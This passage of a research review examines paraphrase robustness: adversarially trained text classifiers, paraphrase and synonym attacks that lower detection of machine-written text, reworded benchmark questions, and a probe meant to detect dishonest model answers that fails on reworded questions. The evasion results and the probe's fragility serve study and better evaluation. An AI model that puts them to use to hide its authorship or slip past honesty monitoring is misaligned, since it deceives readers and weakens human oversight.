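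As the last row of the table shows, this lowered both success rates compared with ordinary training and left accuracy about the same. But it kept less than half of SAFER's gain against synonyms. Training and testing both took their antonyms from WordNet, so the results don't show that the classifier would detect other reversals, such as a changed number. The method suits tasks in which an opposite usually changes the label. In sorting news by topic, pushing "prices rise" and "prices fall" apart would serve no purpose, because they belong to the same topic.

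### Evidence from Bangla

Most of this research uses English. In the Bangla benchmark destroR, Ahmed and colleagues compared adversarial training on paraphrases, on back-translations, and on rewrites from all their attack families. The table shows the attacks' average success rates for each kind of training.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
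| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on everything gave the lowest rate in each row, but the differences are small and come from one run per setting. Oddly, training on back-translations protected against paraphrases slightly better than training on paraphrases did.

The larger problem is that the benchmark has no comparable results for the same models without adversarial training, so there is no way to tell from it how much any of the training helped. In a separate test in the same study, paraphrases fooled a BanglaBERT classifier that had not been adversarially trained about 13% of the time. The average for BanglaBERT after adversarial training was 16.3%. The two tests used different data, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the training did harm, but it isn't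 evidence of a benefit either.

The choice of model mattered more than the training method. The BAE attack succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, which was trained on several Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT, which specialises in Bangla. Ahmed and colleagues think MuRIL's broader vocabulary makes it less dependent on individual words. But the rewrites had no human check, so some of the gap could come from MuRIL missing real changes in meaning. Testing both models on antonym substitutions would help to settle this.

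### What to report

A claim that a classifier is robust should include:

- **Ordinary accuracy**, with and without the defence. A loss of eight points, as with IBP, may cost more than the attacks would.
- **Accuracy under new attacks on the finished system**, including at least one attack that played no part in training. The report should give the constraints and the limit on queries. If the system has a detector, the attacker should try to avoid it.
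- **The same attacks without the defence**, over several training runs, so that readers can see the gain and how much it varies.
- **The terms of any certificate.** These are the synonym list, the number of words that may change, the share of texts certified, and, for a vote, the number of samples and the risk of error.
- **The share of valid rewrites**, as judged by people, both in the training data and among the successful attacks.
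- **A test with changes that matter**, such as antonyms, negations and altered numbers, in which the correct label changes and the classifier should change its answer.
- **False alarms on ordinary texts**, with an estimate of how many alarms would be correct at the rate of attack the service expects.
- **The cost** of training, and of each classification if the defence needs extra runs.

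## Rewriting as a test of detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier that estimates whether a person or an LLM wrote a text. Schools use detectors to check essays, and other organisations use them in hiring and to moderate websites. The correct label depends on where a text came from, not on what it means. An LLM's essay is still machine-written after a program swaps some of its words, even if the swaps ruin its meaning. But when an LLM rewords a person's essay without changing its meaning, people can disagree about whether the result is machine-written.

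### How detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable the words of a text are to a language model. LLMs mostly choose words they rate as probable, while people choose unexpected words more often. The simplest detector computes the average log probability of the tokens in a text, and a high value suggests that a machine wrote it. DetectGPT also changes a few words and measures how far the probability drops, because the drop tends to be larger for text the LLM wrote. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar measurement in a single run of the model.

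Binoculars scores text using two closely related language models, dividing how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) explain in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* that this corrects for odd prompts, which can make text surprising even when an LLM wrote it.

Other detectors are trained classifiers, such as a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and machine text. RADAR was trained alongside a paraphrase model that was learning to fool it.

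### Two measures of accuracy

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. AUROC, called AUC earlier for embeddings, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show how many human-written texts a detector would wrongly flag.

For that reason, researchers also fix the false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that, for example, only 1% of human texts score above it, then report the detection rate, which is the share of machine texts that score above it.

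### The first paraphrase tests

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) used their paraphrase model DIPPER to reword text from three LLMs. They tested five detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate. When DIPPER heavily changed both the words and their order, DetectGPT's detection rate for GPT2-XL text fell from 70.3% to 4.6%.

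The most resistant detector relied on a watermark. The LLM slightly favours certain words as it writes, and a program later counts them. Paraphrasing replaced some of those words, and the detection rate fell from 100% to 57.2%. Even before paraphrasing, GPTZero detected only 13.9% of GPT2-XL's texts and OpenAI's classifier only 21.6%. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

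Krishna and colleagues counted a paraphrase as faithful if its sentence similarity to the original was above 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same passage from a novel. By this standard, 94.3% of the heavily reworded GPT2-XL texts were faithful. Human ratings also suggested that the meaning had mostly survived, but the threshold allows a paraphrase to differ from the original about as much as two literary translations differ from each other.

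They also proposed a defence called retrieval, in which the company that runs an LLM stores everything it writes. To check a suspicious text y′, the company compares it with every stored text yᵢ and computes

score = max over i of cos(y′, yᵢ),

where each text stands for its embedding. With 15 million stored texts and a 1% false-alarm rate, retrieval caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased encyclopedia passages. These figures come from a keyword search, BM25, which worked better than embeddings. That seems odd for a defence against rewording, but DIPPER probably leaves many names and technical terms in place.

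Increasing the store from one million to 15 million texts lowered retrieval's detection rate for encyclopedia passages by almost ten percentage points, and a popular service would have far more texts. Retrieval also caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token passages. Only the company that runs the LLM can use the method, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers. It could also let outsiders test whether the LLM had written a particular text for someone.

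*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five successive paraphrases lowered the accuracy of retrieval-based detection by 75%. It adds that nobody knows whether the paraphrased texts kept their original meaning. If their meaning changed, retrieval had little left to match.

### RAID

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) made paraphrasing part of a standard benchmark for detectors. It has more than six million texts, with output from 11 LLMs in eight genres, such as news, recipes and poetry. It alters each text in 11 ways, including synonym substitution and paraphrasing with DIPPER. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for some of the 12 detectors.

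| Detector | Type | Unaltered | DIPPER | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Predictability | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 73.6% | 71.8% | 34.0% |
| GLTR | Predictability | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | Trained classifier | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
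| Originality | Commercial | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |

DIPPER hardly affected Binoculars, and both DIPPER and synonym substitution improved the RoBERTa detector's performance. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa detector improved because DIPPER and the synonym program are based on models from about the same time as GPT-2, so their output may resemble the text the detector was trained on.

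The choice of LLM and its settings could affect detection more than any rewrite. Binoculars, a detector, identified all the news articles that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely word, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote by choosing words at random according to their probabilities, with a penalty for repetition.

### Altering human text too

A test that alters only the machine texts can't show how detectors classify human text that has been edited. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, therefore applied the same alterations to human and machine texts. They tested nine detectors on 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two benchmarks, RAID and DetectRL. They set each threshold using half of the unaltered human texts and checked it on the other half.

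The next table gives their main results for rewrites on RAID. The AUROC columns compare altered machine texts with unaltered human ones, and the last three columns give detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, DIPPER | AUROC, synonyms | Detected, unaltered | Detected, DIPPER | Detected, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.673 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
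| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.583 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.550 | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Average log probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.514 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.696 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

After one pass of DIPPER, Binoculars ranked the texts better but caught fewer of them. Both results can be right, as a rough calculation shows. Before paraphrasing, 74% of machine texts scored above the threshold, which means that they outranked almost every human text. To give an AUROC of 0.854, the other 26% must have outranked about 44% of human texts on average:

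0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.44 ≈ 0.854.

After paraphrasing, 68% were above the threshold and the AUROC was 0.935, so the remaining 32% must have outranked about 80% of human texts:

0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.80 ≈ 0.935.

DIPPER apparently raised the scores of the least machine-like texts, but not enough to cross the threshold. Such increases improve AUROC without changing the detection rate. Meanwhile, some other texts fell from above the threshold to below it. The detection rate is the more useful measure for someone deciding whether to accuse a writer.

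DIPPER is a language model, so paraphrasing with it also makes human texts more machine-like. When Shill and Nandi compared paraphrased machine texts with paraphrased human ones, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.81, lower than without paraphrasing. At the original threshold, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%.

Other alterations had the same effect. Across the 162 combinations of detector and alteration in the two benchmarks, AUROC rose significantly in 31 when only the machine texts were altered, and in none when both human and machine texts were. The most extreme results came from inserting invisible characters, which isn't rewriting. The detector based on average log probability then flagged 98% of human texts, but a simple program could remove the characters and reverse the effect.

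Shill and Nandi also tried a defence that paraphrased each text five times and gave the results to Fast-DetectGPT. The detector's AUROC on unaltered texts fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphrases replaced much of the wording that distinguished the original writers.

### Why synonyms lower the scores

Synonym substitution makes predictability-based detectors less accurate because it replaces probable words with less probable ones. Suppose an LLM's sentence has ten words, each with a probability of 0.5, so the average log probability is −0.69. Replacing two of the words with synonyms of probability 0.01 lowers the average to −1.48, a drop of about 0.8. If a person's sentence has ten words of probability 0.1, the same change lowers the average from −2.30 to −2.76, a drop of about 0.5. The LLM sentence's average falls more because its words were more probable to begin with.

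In the experiment, rewriting changed the Binoculars and Lastde scores of machine texts more than twice as much as those of human texts. The difference was smaller for the other predictability-based detectors. With average log probability, for example, the scores of machine texts changed only about 1.2 times as much.

Synonym substitution barely changed the AUROC of the trained classifiers, which Shill and Nandi describe as nearly unaffected, but it cut RADAR's detection rate by a third and RoBERTa's by about a quarter. On this evidence, neither is a good alternative to Binoculars, which detected 30% of machine texts even after synonym substitution, more than either detected when the texts were unaltered.

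### Did the synonyms keep the meaning?

Shill and Nandi call synonym substitution meaning-preserving. The substitution program changed about 21% of the words, and the average sentence similarity to the original was 0.917, compared with 0.874 for DIPPER. No human readers checked the texts. Sentence similarity is weak evidence that meaning was preserved, because it can stay high when a few changed words reverse the meaning, and it tends to be higher for texts that keep most of their original words.

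The altered texts came from RAID, and the way Dugan and colleagues made them gives more reason for doubt. Their program masks a word, takes BERT's 20 most likely replacements, and keeps those that have the same part of speech as the original word and a word-embedding cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5. This is infilling, which often produces a fluent word with a different meaning.

Their example is a review of the film *Fast Five*. The original praises the idea of "bringing back" Vin Diesel and the late Paul Walker. The altered version praises the idea of "taking down" Vin Diesel and the late Scott Davis.

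One example can't establish how common such errors are. But replacing 21% of a 300-word text changes 63 words, so even if nine in ten replacements were good, about six would be wrong. The measured fall in detection is real, since the altered texts are still machine-written. But it probably overstates how easily someone could avoid detection with a text worth using, because errors like those in the *Fast Five* review would probably attract attention themselves.

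### Other ways of paraphrasing

Other kinds of paraphrasing can give different results from DIPPER. On DetectRL, DIPPER raised the detection rate for five of the nine detectors, including Binoculars (from 73% to 78%), while back-translation lowered the rate for Binoculars to 9%. Shill and Nandi conclude that paraphrasing no longer defeats detectors unless it is designed to. Their back-translation result contradicts this, although they don't report how well the translations kept the meaning.

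Tools built to evade detection can lower detection rates much further than a single pass of DIPPER. Shportko and Verbitsky tested one commercial tool on 201 machine texts, combined these with 201 human texts, and measured F1.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Five simple features, such as word length | 0.721 | 0.668 |

They conclude that paraphrasing weakens the best detectors most. The results for single detectors don't support this, because RoBERTa scored higher than Binoculars both before and after paraphrasing. They also write that RoBERTa showed almost no decline, although its score fell by 0.099. The scores before paraphrasing come from a much larger test set, so part of each change may be due to the different texts.

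The later F1 scores are also worse than they look. If these are ordinary F1 scores for the machine class, a detector that flagged all 402 texts would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Binoculars and RoBERTa scored lower than that, and the simple features scored about the same.

### When an LLM rewrites a person's text

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the origin of a text's content from the origin of its wording. They took 1,800 human texts from news articles, stories and web pages. Four LLMs with 3 to 9 billion parameters each wrote a new text on the same topic, reworded the human text, and reworded their own new text. The instructions for both kinds of rewording were nearly identical. These are the detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

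| Detector | Written by an LLM | LLM text, reworded by the same LLM | Human text, reworded by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Rewording LLM-written text with the same LLM made little difference to detection, but the detectors missed most of the human texts that an LLM had reworded. One likely reason is that a reworded human text keeps the person's facts, names and order of ideas, which the LLM might not have chosen itself.

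The LLMs also changed the human texts more. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the average edit distance was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for LLM texts. Perrone and Romano therefore don't claim that the origin of the content explains the whole gap. Rewording both kinds of text by the same amount would be a better test.

A low figure in the last column can be good or bad, depending on what the detector is for. Perrone and Romano count each unflagged text as a miss, so they treat a rate of about 15% as far too low. Shill and Nandi count polished human text as human, which makes each flag a false positive and a similar rate far too high. In DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts that an LLM had polished, close to the 15.1% here.

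A publisher that bans any use of LLMs would want the detector to flag these texts, but a school that lets students correct their grammar with an LLM would not. Each has to decide which uses it forbids before it can judge a detector's accuracy.

### False accusations

A 1% false-alarm rate applies only to texts like those used to set the threshold. If 1,000 students write essays without help, a detector with that rate should wrongly flag about ten. If all of them have an LLM polish their essays, Binoculars would flag about 140, going by the DetectRL figure. Retrieval could flag nearly all of them, because the company running the LLM would have stored the polished versions.

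Translation can have the same effect, depending on the detector. RADAR flagged 37% of human texts after back-translation, while the other eight detectors flagged almost none. Someone who drafts an essay in Spanish and translates it with a program could face a similar risk, though Shill and Nandi didn't test one-way translation. They also cite Liang and colleagues (2023), who found that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, possibly without any help from a machine.

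Short texts cause further errors. When Shill and Nandi cut human texts to 50 words but kept the same threshold, RADAR flagged 61% of them as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT did not produce more false positives, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%.

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, give a mathematical reason why detectors need long texts. An LLM's output includes sentences that a person could easily have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". If these make up a share α of the text and the sentences are independent, the number of sentences that even the best detector needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². If half the sentences are of this kind, the detector needs about four times as many sentences as when none are.

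Users may also leave a detector at a convenient threshold, such as 0.5. At that threshold, Dugan and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of ordinary human texts and a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers flagged 15.8%. An organisation that wants a 1% false-alarm rate should therefore set the threshold itself, using texts by the kind of people whose writing it will check. The sample should include short, translated and edited texts if the organisation permits them.

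Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors in any disciplinary case. Perrone and Romano would allow a score as one uncertain piece of evidence, but not as the only basis for a serious judgement about who wrote a text. Even this limited use requires caution, because an investigator who has already seen a high score may read an innocent writer's ordinary phrases as signs of machine writing.

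## Rewording the questions used to evaluate language models

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, though people could ask it in thousands of ways. Suppose a model would correctly answer a share pᵢ of the valid rewordings of question i. Testing the model on one wording gives a single right or wrong result, which is a poor estimate of pᵢ. Two models with pᵢ values of 0.95 and 0.55 can easily get the same result.

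### Four scores from the same answers

The table shows invented results for four questions, each asked as published and in three rewordings.

| Question | As published | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The model answers two of the four published questions correctly, so its ordinary score is 50%. Faghih and colleagues define three more scores. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise. There are N questions, and question i has kᵢ wordings, including the original.

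- The average score is (1/N) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ. In the example it is 8/16, or 50%.
- The best-case score is (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ, which counts a question if the model gets any wording right. Here it is 75%.
- The every-wording score is (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ, which counts a question only if the model gets all the wordings right. Here it is 25%.

Faghih and colleagues treat the best-case score as a measure of what a model knows, because a model would rarely guess a free-form answer correctly. This assumption is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but less so for a question with only two or three plausible answers. Each additional wording also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

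### Steady averages, changing answers

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues published results for 13 models on four benchmarks, using the rewordings that had passed their pipeline. They turned off random sampling so that only the wording would change a model's answers. The average score on the reworded questions was usually within five percentage points of the score on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away.

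Individual results changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the published wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Up to 47% of questions had conflicting results. These maximums come from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For GPT-4.1, the strongest commercial model in the study, the first figure ranged from 3% to 14% across the four benchmarks, and the second from 8% to 30%.

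GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA show how the changes cancel out. The model answered 76.3% of the published questions correctly. A majority vote over the wordings turned 5.8% of those right answers wrong and 13.5% of the other answers right. The net change is

0.237 × 13.5 − 0.763 × 5.8 ≈ −1.2 percentage points,

although about 7.6% of all the questions had changed between correct and not correct.

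Some of the other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, since the two factual benchmarks counted declining to answer as a separate result. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, got almost nothing right on SimpleQA, yet 9% of its results changed, mostly in this way.

These are some of the scores on TruthfulQA:

| Model | As published | Average | Best case | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
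| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning before answering | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

The gap between Qwen-3 32B's last two scores narrowed from 31 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, though the two rows cover different numbers of questions (388 and 275).

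Some of the figures published by Faghih and colleagues are inconsistent. They report that GPT-4.1 had conflicting results on 21.0% of the questions, but its best-case and every-wording scores differ by 27.2 points, which implies a share of at least 27.2%. They also give its every-wording score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though the broad pattern is clear.

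The averages are steady partly because a benchmark has many questions. If the wording affects each question independently, the standard error it adds to a score is

√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (N · k)),

where k is the number of wordings per question. Two random wordings of a TruthfulQA question gave GPT-4.1 different results about 10% of the time. This rate is the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 0.05. With 405 questions and one wording each, the standard error is √(0.05/405), or 1.1 points. The choice of questions adds about twice as much. A benchmark with one wording per question can therefore give a reasonable overall score, but it can't show which questions the model answers reliably. The calculation also leaves out anything that affects every question in the same way, such as a formal tone throughout.

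### Memorised questions or bad rewordings?

A model that has memorised a benchmark should do worse when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain the effect of rewording, because rewording also turned wrong answers into right ones. But on GSM8K, all 13 models scored lower on average on the reworded questions than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points.

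Bad rewordings could explain much of that drop. Human readers disagreed with the pipeline's approval of 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If every such rewording led to an answer marked wrong, a model with 94% accuracy would lose about seven points. The majority-vote results support this explanation, since a few bad rewordings rarely change the most common answer. GPT-4.1's score was 94.0% as published, 89.7% on average and 93.6% by majority vote.

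Stricter filtering of rewordings makes little difference to the results for weak models but lowers the measured instability of strong ones, although Faghih and colleagues conclude that it leaves their findings unchanged. When GPT-5 also had to approve each GSM8K rewording, the share of questions whose result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Strong models make so few errors that bad rewordings can cause much of their apparent instability.

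### Phi-4 and the number of attempts

Thakur and colleagues report much wider ranges in their August 2026 paper on BenchDrift, a system that rewords benchmark problems. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, but its every-wording score was 38.2% and its best-case score was 99.2%.

The low figure doesn't mean that Phi-4 fails most rewordings. If each of k rewordings independently has a chance q of breaking a right answer, then

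every-wording score = ordinary score × (1 − q)ᵏ.

Thakur and colleagues give the average number of rewordings per problem as 20.2 in one place and roughly 13 in another. To produce Phi-4's 38.2%, q must be 4.4% if k = 20, or 6.6% if k = 13. The next table keeps q at 4.4% and changes only the number of rewordings.

| Rewordings per problem | Every-wording score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 60% |
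| 20 | 38% |
| 50 | 10% |

An every-wording score therefore means little without the number of rewordings behind it, and the same applies to the best-case score.

The real curve is less steep because some problems evidently fail in many wordings, while others almost never do. Across all the models and benchmarks, at least one rewording changed the result for 67.2% of problems, and a single random rewording changed it for about 20%. If all problems were equally fragile, a single random rewording would change the result for only 5% to 8% of them.

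Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose more right answers than they gain when questions are reworded. This is largely because a model that already scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4. But Phi-4 kept 41% of its right answers through every rewording, while the much weaker Mistral-7B kept 6%.

### What counted as a rewording

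Many of BenchDrift's changes go beyond paraphrase. It can set a problem in the working life of a farmer or an artist, turn it into something like a computer program, or break it into a series of smaller questions. Breaking a problem up caused the largest loss, with the models losing 48.9% of their right answers. They lost 41.2% with the program-like form, 27.9% with a narrative style, and 11.7% with extra blank space, which changes no words.

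No human checked the rewordings, and one published example looks doubtful. The original problem gives enough information to calculate the total thickness of four books. The version broken into questions asks how thick the books are, but the excerpt that Thakur and colleagues print includes none of the measurements. They count Phi-4's answer that there was not enough information as a failure, but it was correct if the full version also lacks the measurements.

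In another example, where the rewording seems fair, Qwen3-8B could work out the price of four apples and two oranges in a store, but failed when the question moved the sale to a farmers' market and kept the same prices and quantities.

However, something other than wording may have affected that model's results. Thakur and colleagues give its ordinary GSM8K score as 48.0%, while Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2% without extended reasoning. The two teams used different samples of problems, but that can't explain a difference of 45 points. One possible cause is a limit on output length that cut off some answers, which would produce failures that look like sensitivity to wording.

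The BenchDrift experiments tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that small models give unstable answers when a problem is presented differently, but weak evidence about the effect of pure paraphrase or about the best current models.

### Evidence from stronger models

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested GPT-5 with rewordings designed to be difficult. They trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions, rewarding it when another small model wrongly answered a paraphrase that DeepSeek-V3 had judged to keep the meaning. The table covers only questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in their published wording. The last column shows what the five-rewording figure would be if failures were independent.

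| Question set | One rewording breaks the answer | At least one of five does | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 27% |

Rewording questions affected GPT-5 much less than the open models. Of the TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-32B originally answered correctly, it got 48.4% wrong after a single rewording and 86.9% wrong in at least one of five rewordings.

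GPT-5 probably fails less often than this for ordinary users, because the training favoured rewordings that cause errors. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether rewordings kept the original meaning during both training and testing, so the paraphrase model may have learned to change the meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 misses. Human checks of the rewordings that GPT-5 failed would show how often this happened.

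GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Larger models and models that reason before answering were generally more consistent in these experiments, so the best current models are probably even more consistent. But their answers may still be unreliable on questions near the limit of their knowledge, and a harder benchmark would contain more of those questions.

### A decision-making test in new words

Safety researchers often use prompts that share a similar form to infer a model's tendencies, such as whether it favours one kind of action. If a result depends on that form, it may not hold outside the test.

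In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how often models prioritize a person or animal in little danger over an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, steady rain starts to fall on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to choose which to move under an awning first.

In a robustness check published in October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of the 285 prompts once. Two other LLMs checked that each rewording kept the meaning and the details of the task, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. They accepted 262 rewordings, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read. Each model answered every prompt four times. The table shows how often each model chose the person or animal.

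| Model | Published wording | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.6% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four models still showed the tendency after the rewording, which supports the claim that it isn't produced by one particular phrasing. Rewording could still have had an effect, since the interval for GLM 5.3 Flash includes a rise of nine points, which would increase its original rate by half. The intervals are wide because the prompts come from only 34 basic situations, so many of them are close variants. Li and colleagues also say that other rewordings might have an effect.

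They also compared overall rates rather than answers to individual prompts, so opposite changes could have cancelled out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. One LLM labelled the free-text answers to the reworded prompts, but a panel of LLMs had labelled the answers to the original prompts, so a small change in the rate could come from the difference in labelling.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used paraphrases as a control. After correctly stating earlier in a conversation that the object was at greater risk, the model dots3-note-prev chose the object 97.1% of the time. That figure fell to 81.5% when the researchers edited the earlier statements to remove the conclusion, and to 91.4% when they only paraphrased the statements. Losing the conclusion therefore accounts for about 9.9 points of the 15.6-point drop, and the other 5.7 may come from changing the text. Other experiments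 that edit a prompt or a model's reasoning could use the same control.

### An "honesty direction" on reworded questions

Researchers also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in those activations that separates honest from dishonest answers. Zolfaghari (May 2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tried this with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the copies apart.

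On the original TruthfulQA questions, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.9997. On reworded versions of 106 questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing. Synonym substitution, changes to sentence structure and back-translation all had about the same effect. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends largely on the surface wording of the questions.

Another result makes it doubtful that the direction is tied to the wording of TruthfulQA. For four of the five models, the same kind of probe worked almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99) on MMLU, which has completely different questions. A direction tied to TruthfulQA's wording should have failed there too, because the two benchmarks differ by much more than a few synonyms.

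A change in the models is a more likely cause. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and warns that the copies in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings. In a control experiment, probes also distinguished two copies fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise particular fine-tuned copies, and failed when those copies changed. Testing the original questions on the same copies that processed the rewordings would help settle this.

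The experiment is still a good reason not to use such a probe as a lie detector. A near-perfect AUC on the training questions isn't enough evidence that a probe detects honesty. But the fall to 0.52–0.59 doesn't prove that rewording alone breaks these probes, and it is weak evidence about probes built in other ways.

### Averaging, voting and training for consistency

Averaging over several wordings gives a better estimate of a model's accuracy but requires more runs. Averaging also makes it harder to raise a score by choosing a favourable wording. Wahle obtained average gains of about 6% in title writing, text completion and summarisation by rewording the instructions, so a comparison between models is unfair if only one developer has tuned the prompt.

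Majority voting across wordings improves accuracy on questions that the model gets right in most wordings and reduces it on the others. If the model's success on each wording were independent, a vote over nine wordings would raise a 70% chance of a right answer to 90%, but would lower a 30% chance to 10%. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how many questions are of each kind.

In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings for every model, so it was the only model that voted over its own. With voting, it scored 0.6 to 2.7 points lower on all four benchmarks than it did with the published wording. On GSM8K, though, voting recovered most of the points lost to rewording. Voting may therefore help when users phrase questions badly, but it didn't improve results on carefully written ones.

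Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before giving a single answer. Six of seven models then answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, mainly because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. This would make the method a bad choice where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

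Training can make a model more consistent. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, then tested it on up to eight rewordings of each question. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 writing the test rewordings:

| Question set | Average | Every wording | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, before training | 21.6% | 5.7% | 42.0% |
| SimpleQuestions, after training | 26.3% | 18.3% | 36.0% |
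| PopQA, before training | 15.9% | 6.1% | 26.5% |
| PopQA, after training | 17.9% | 10.6% | 24.5% |

The every-wording score rose a great deal, and the best-case score fell. The model had become more consistent, but on some questions this meant being wrong in every wording. The gain on PopQA is better evidence that consistency carries over to another dataset, since the training questions came from SimpleQuestions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of extra practice at short factual questions. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on the published wordings for the same number of steps would separate the two.

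Developers should also check that the model still changes its answer when a new name, number or negation changes the correct answer, as they should with classifiers trained to ignore synonyms.

### A protocol for reworded benchmarks

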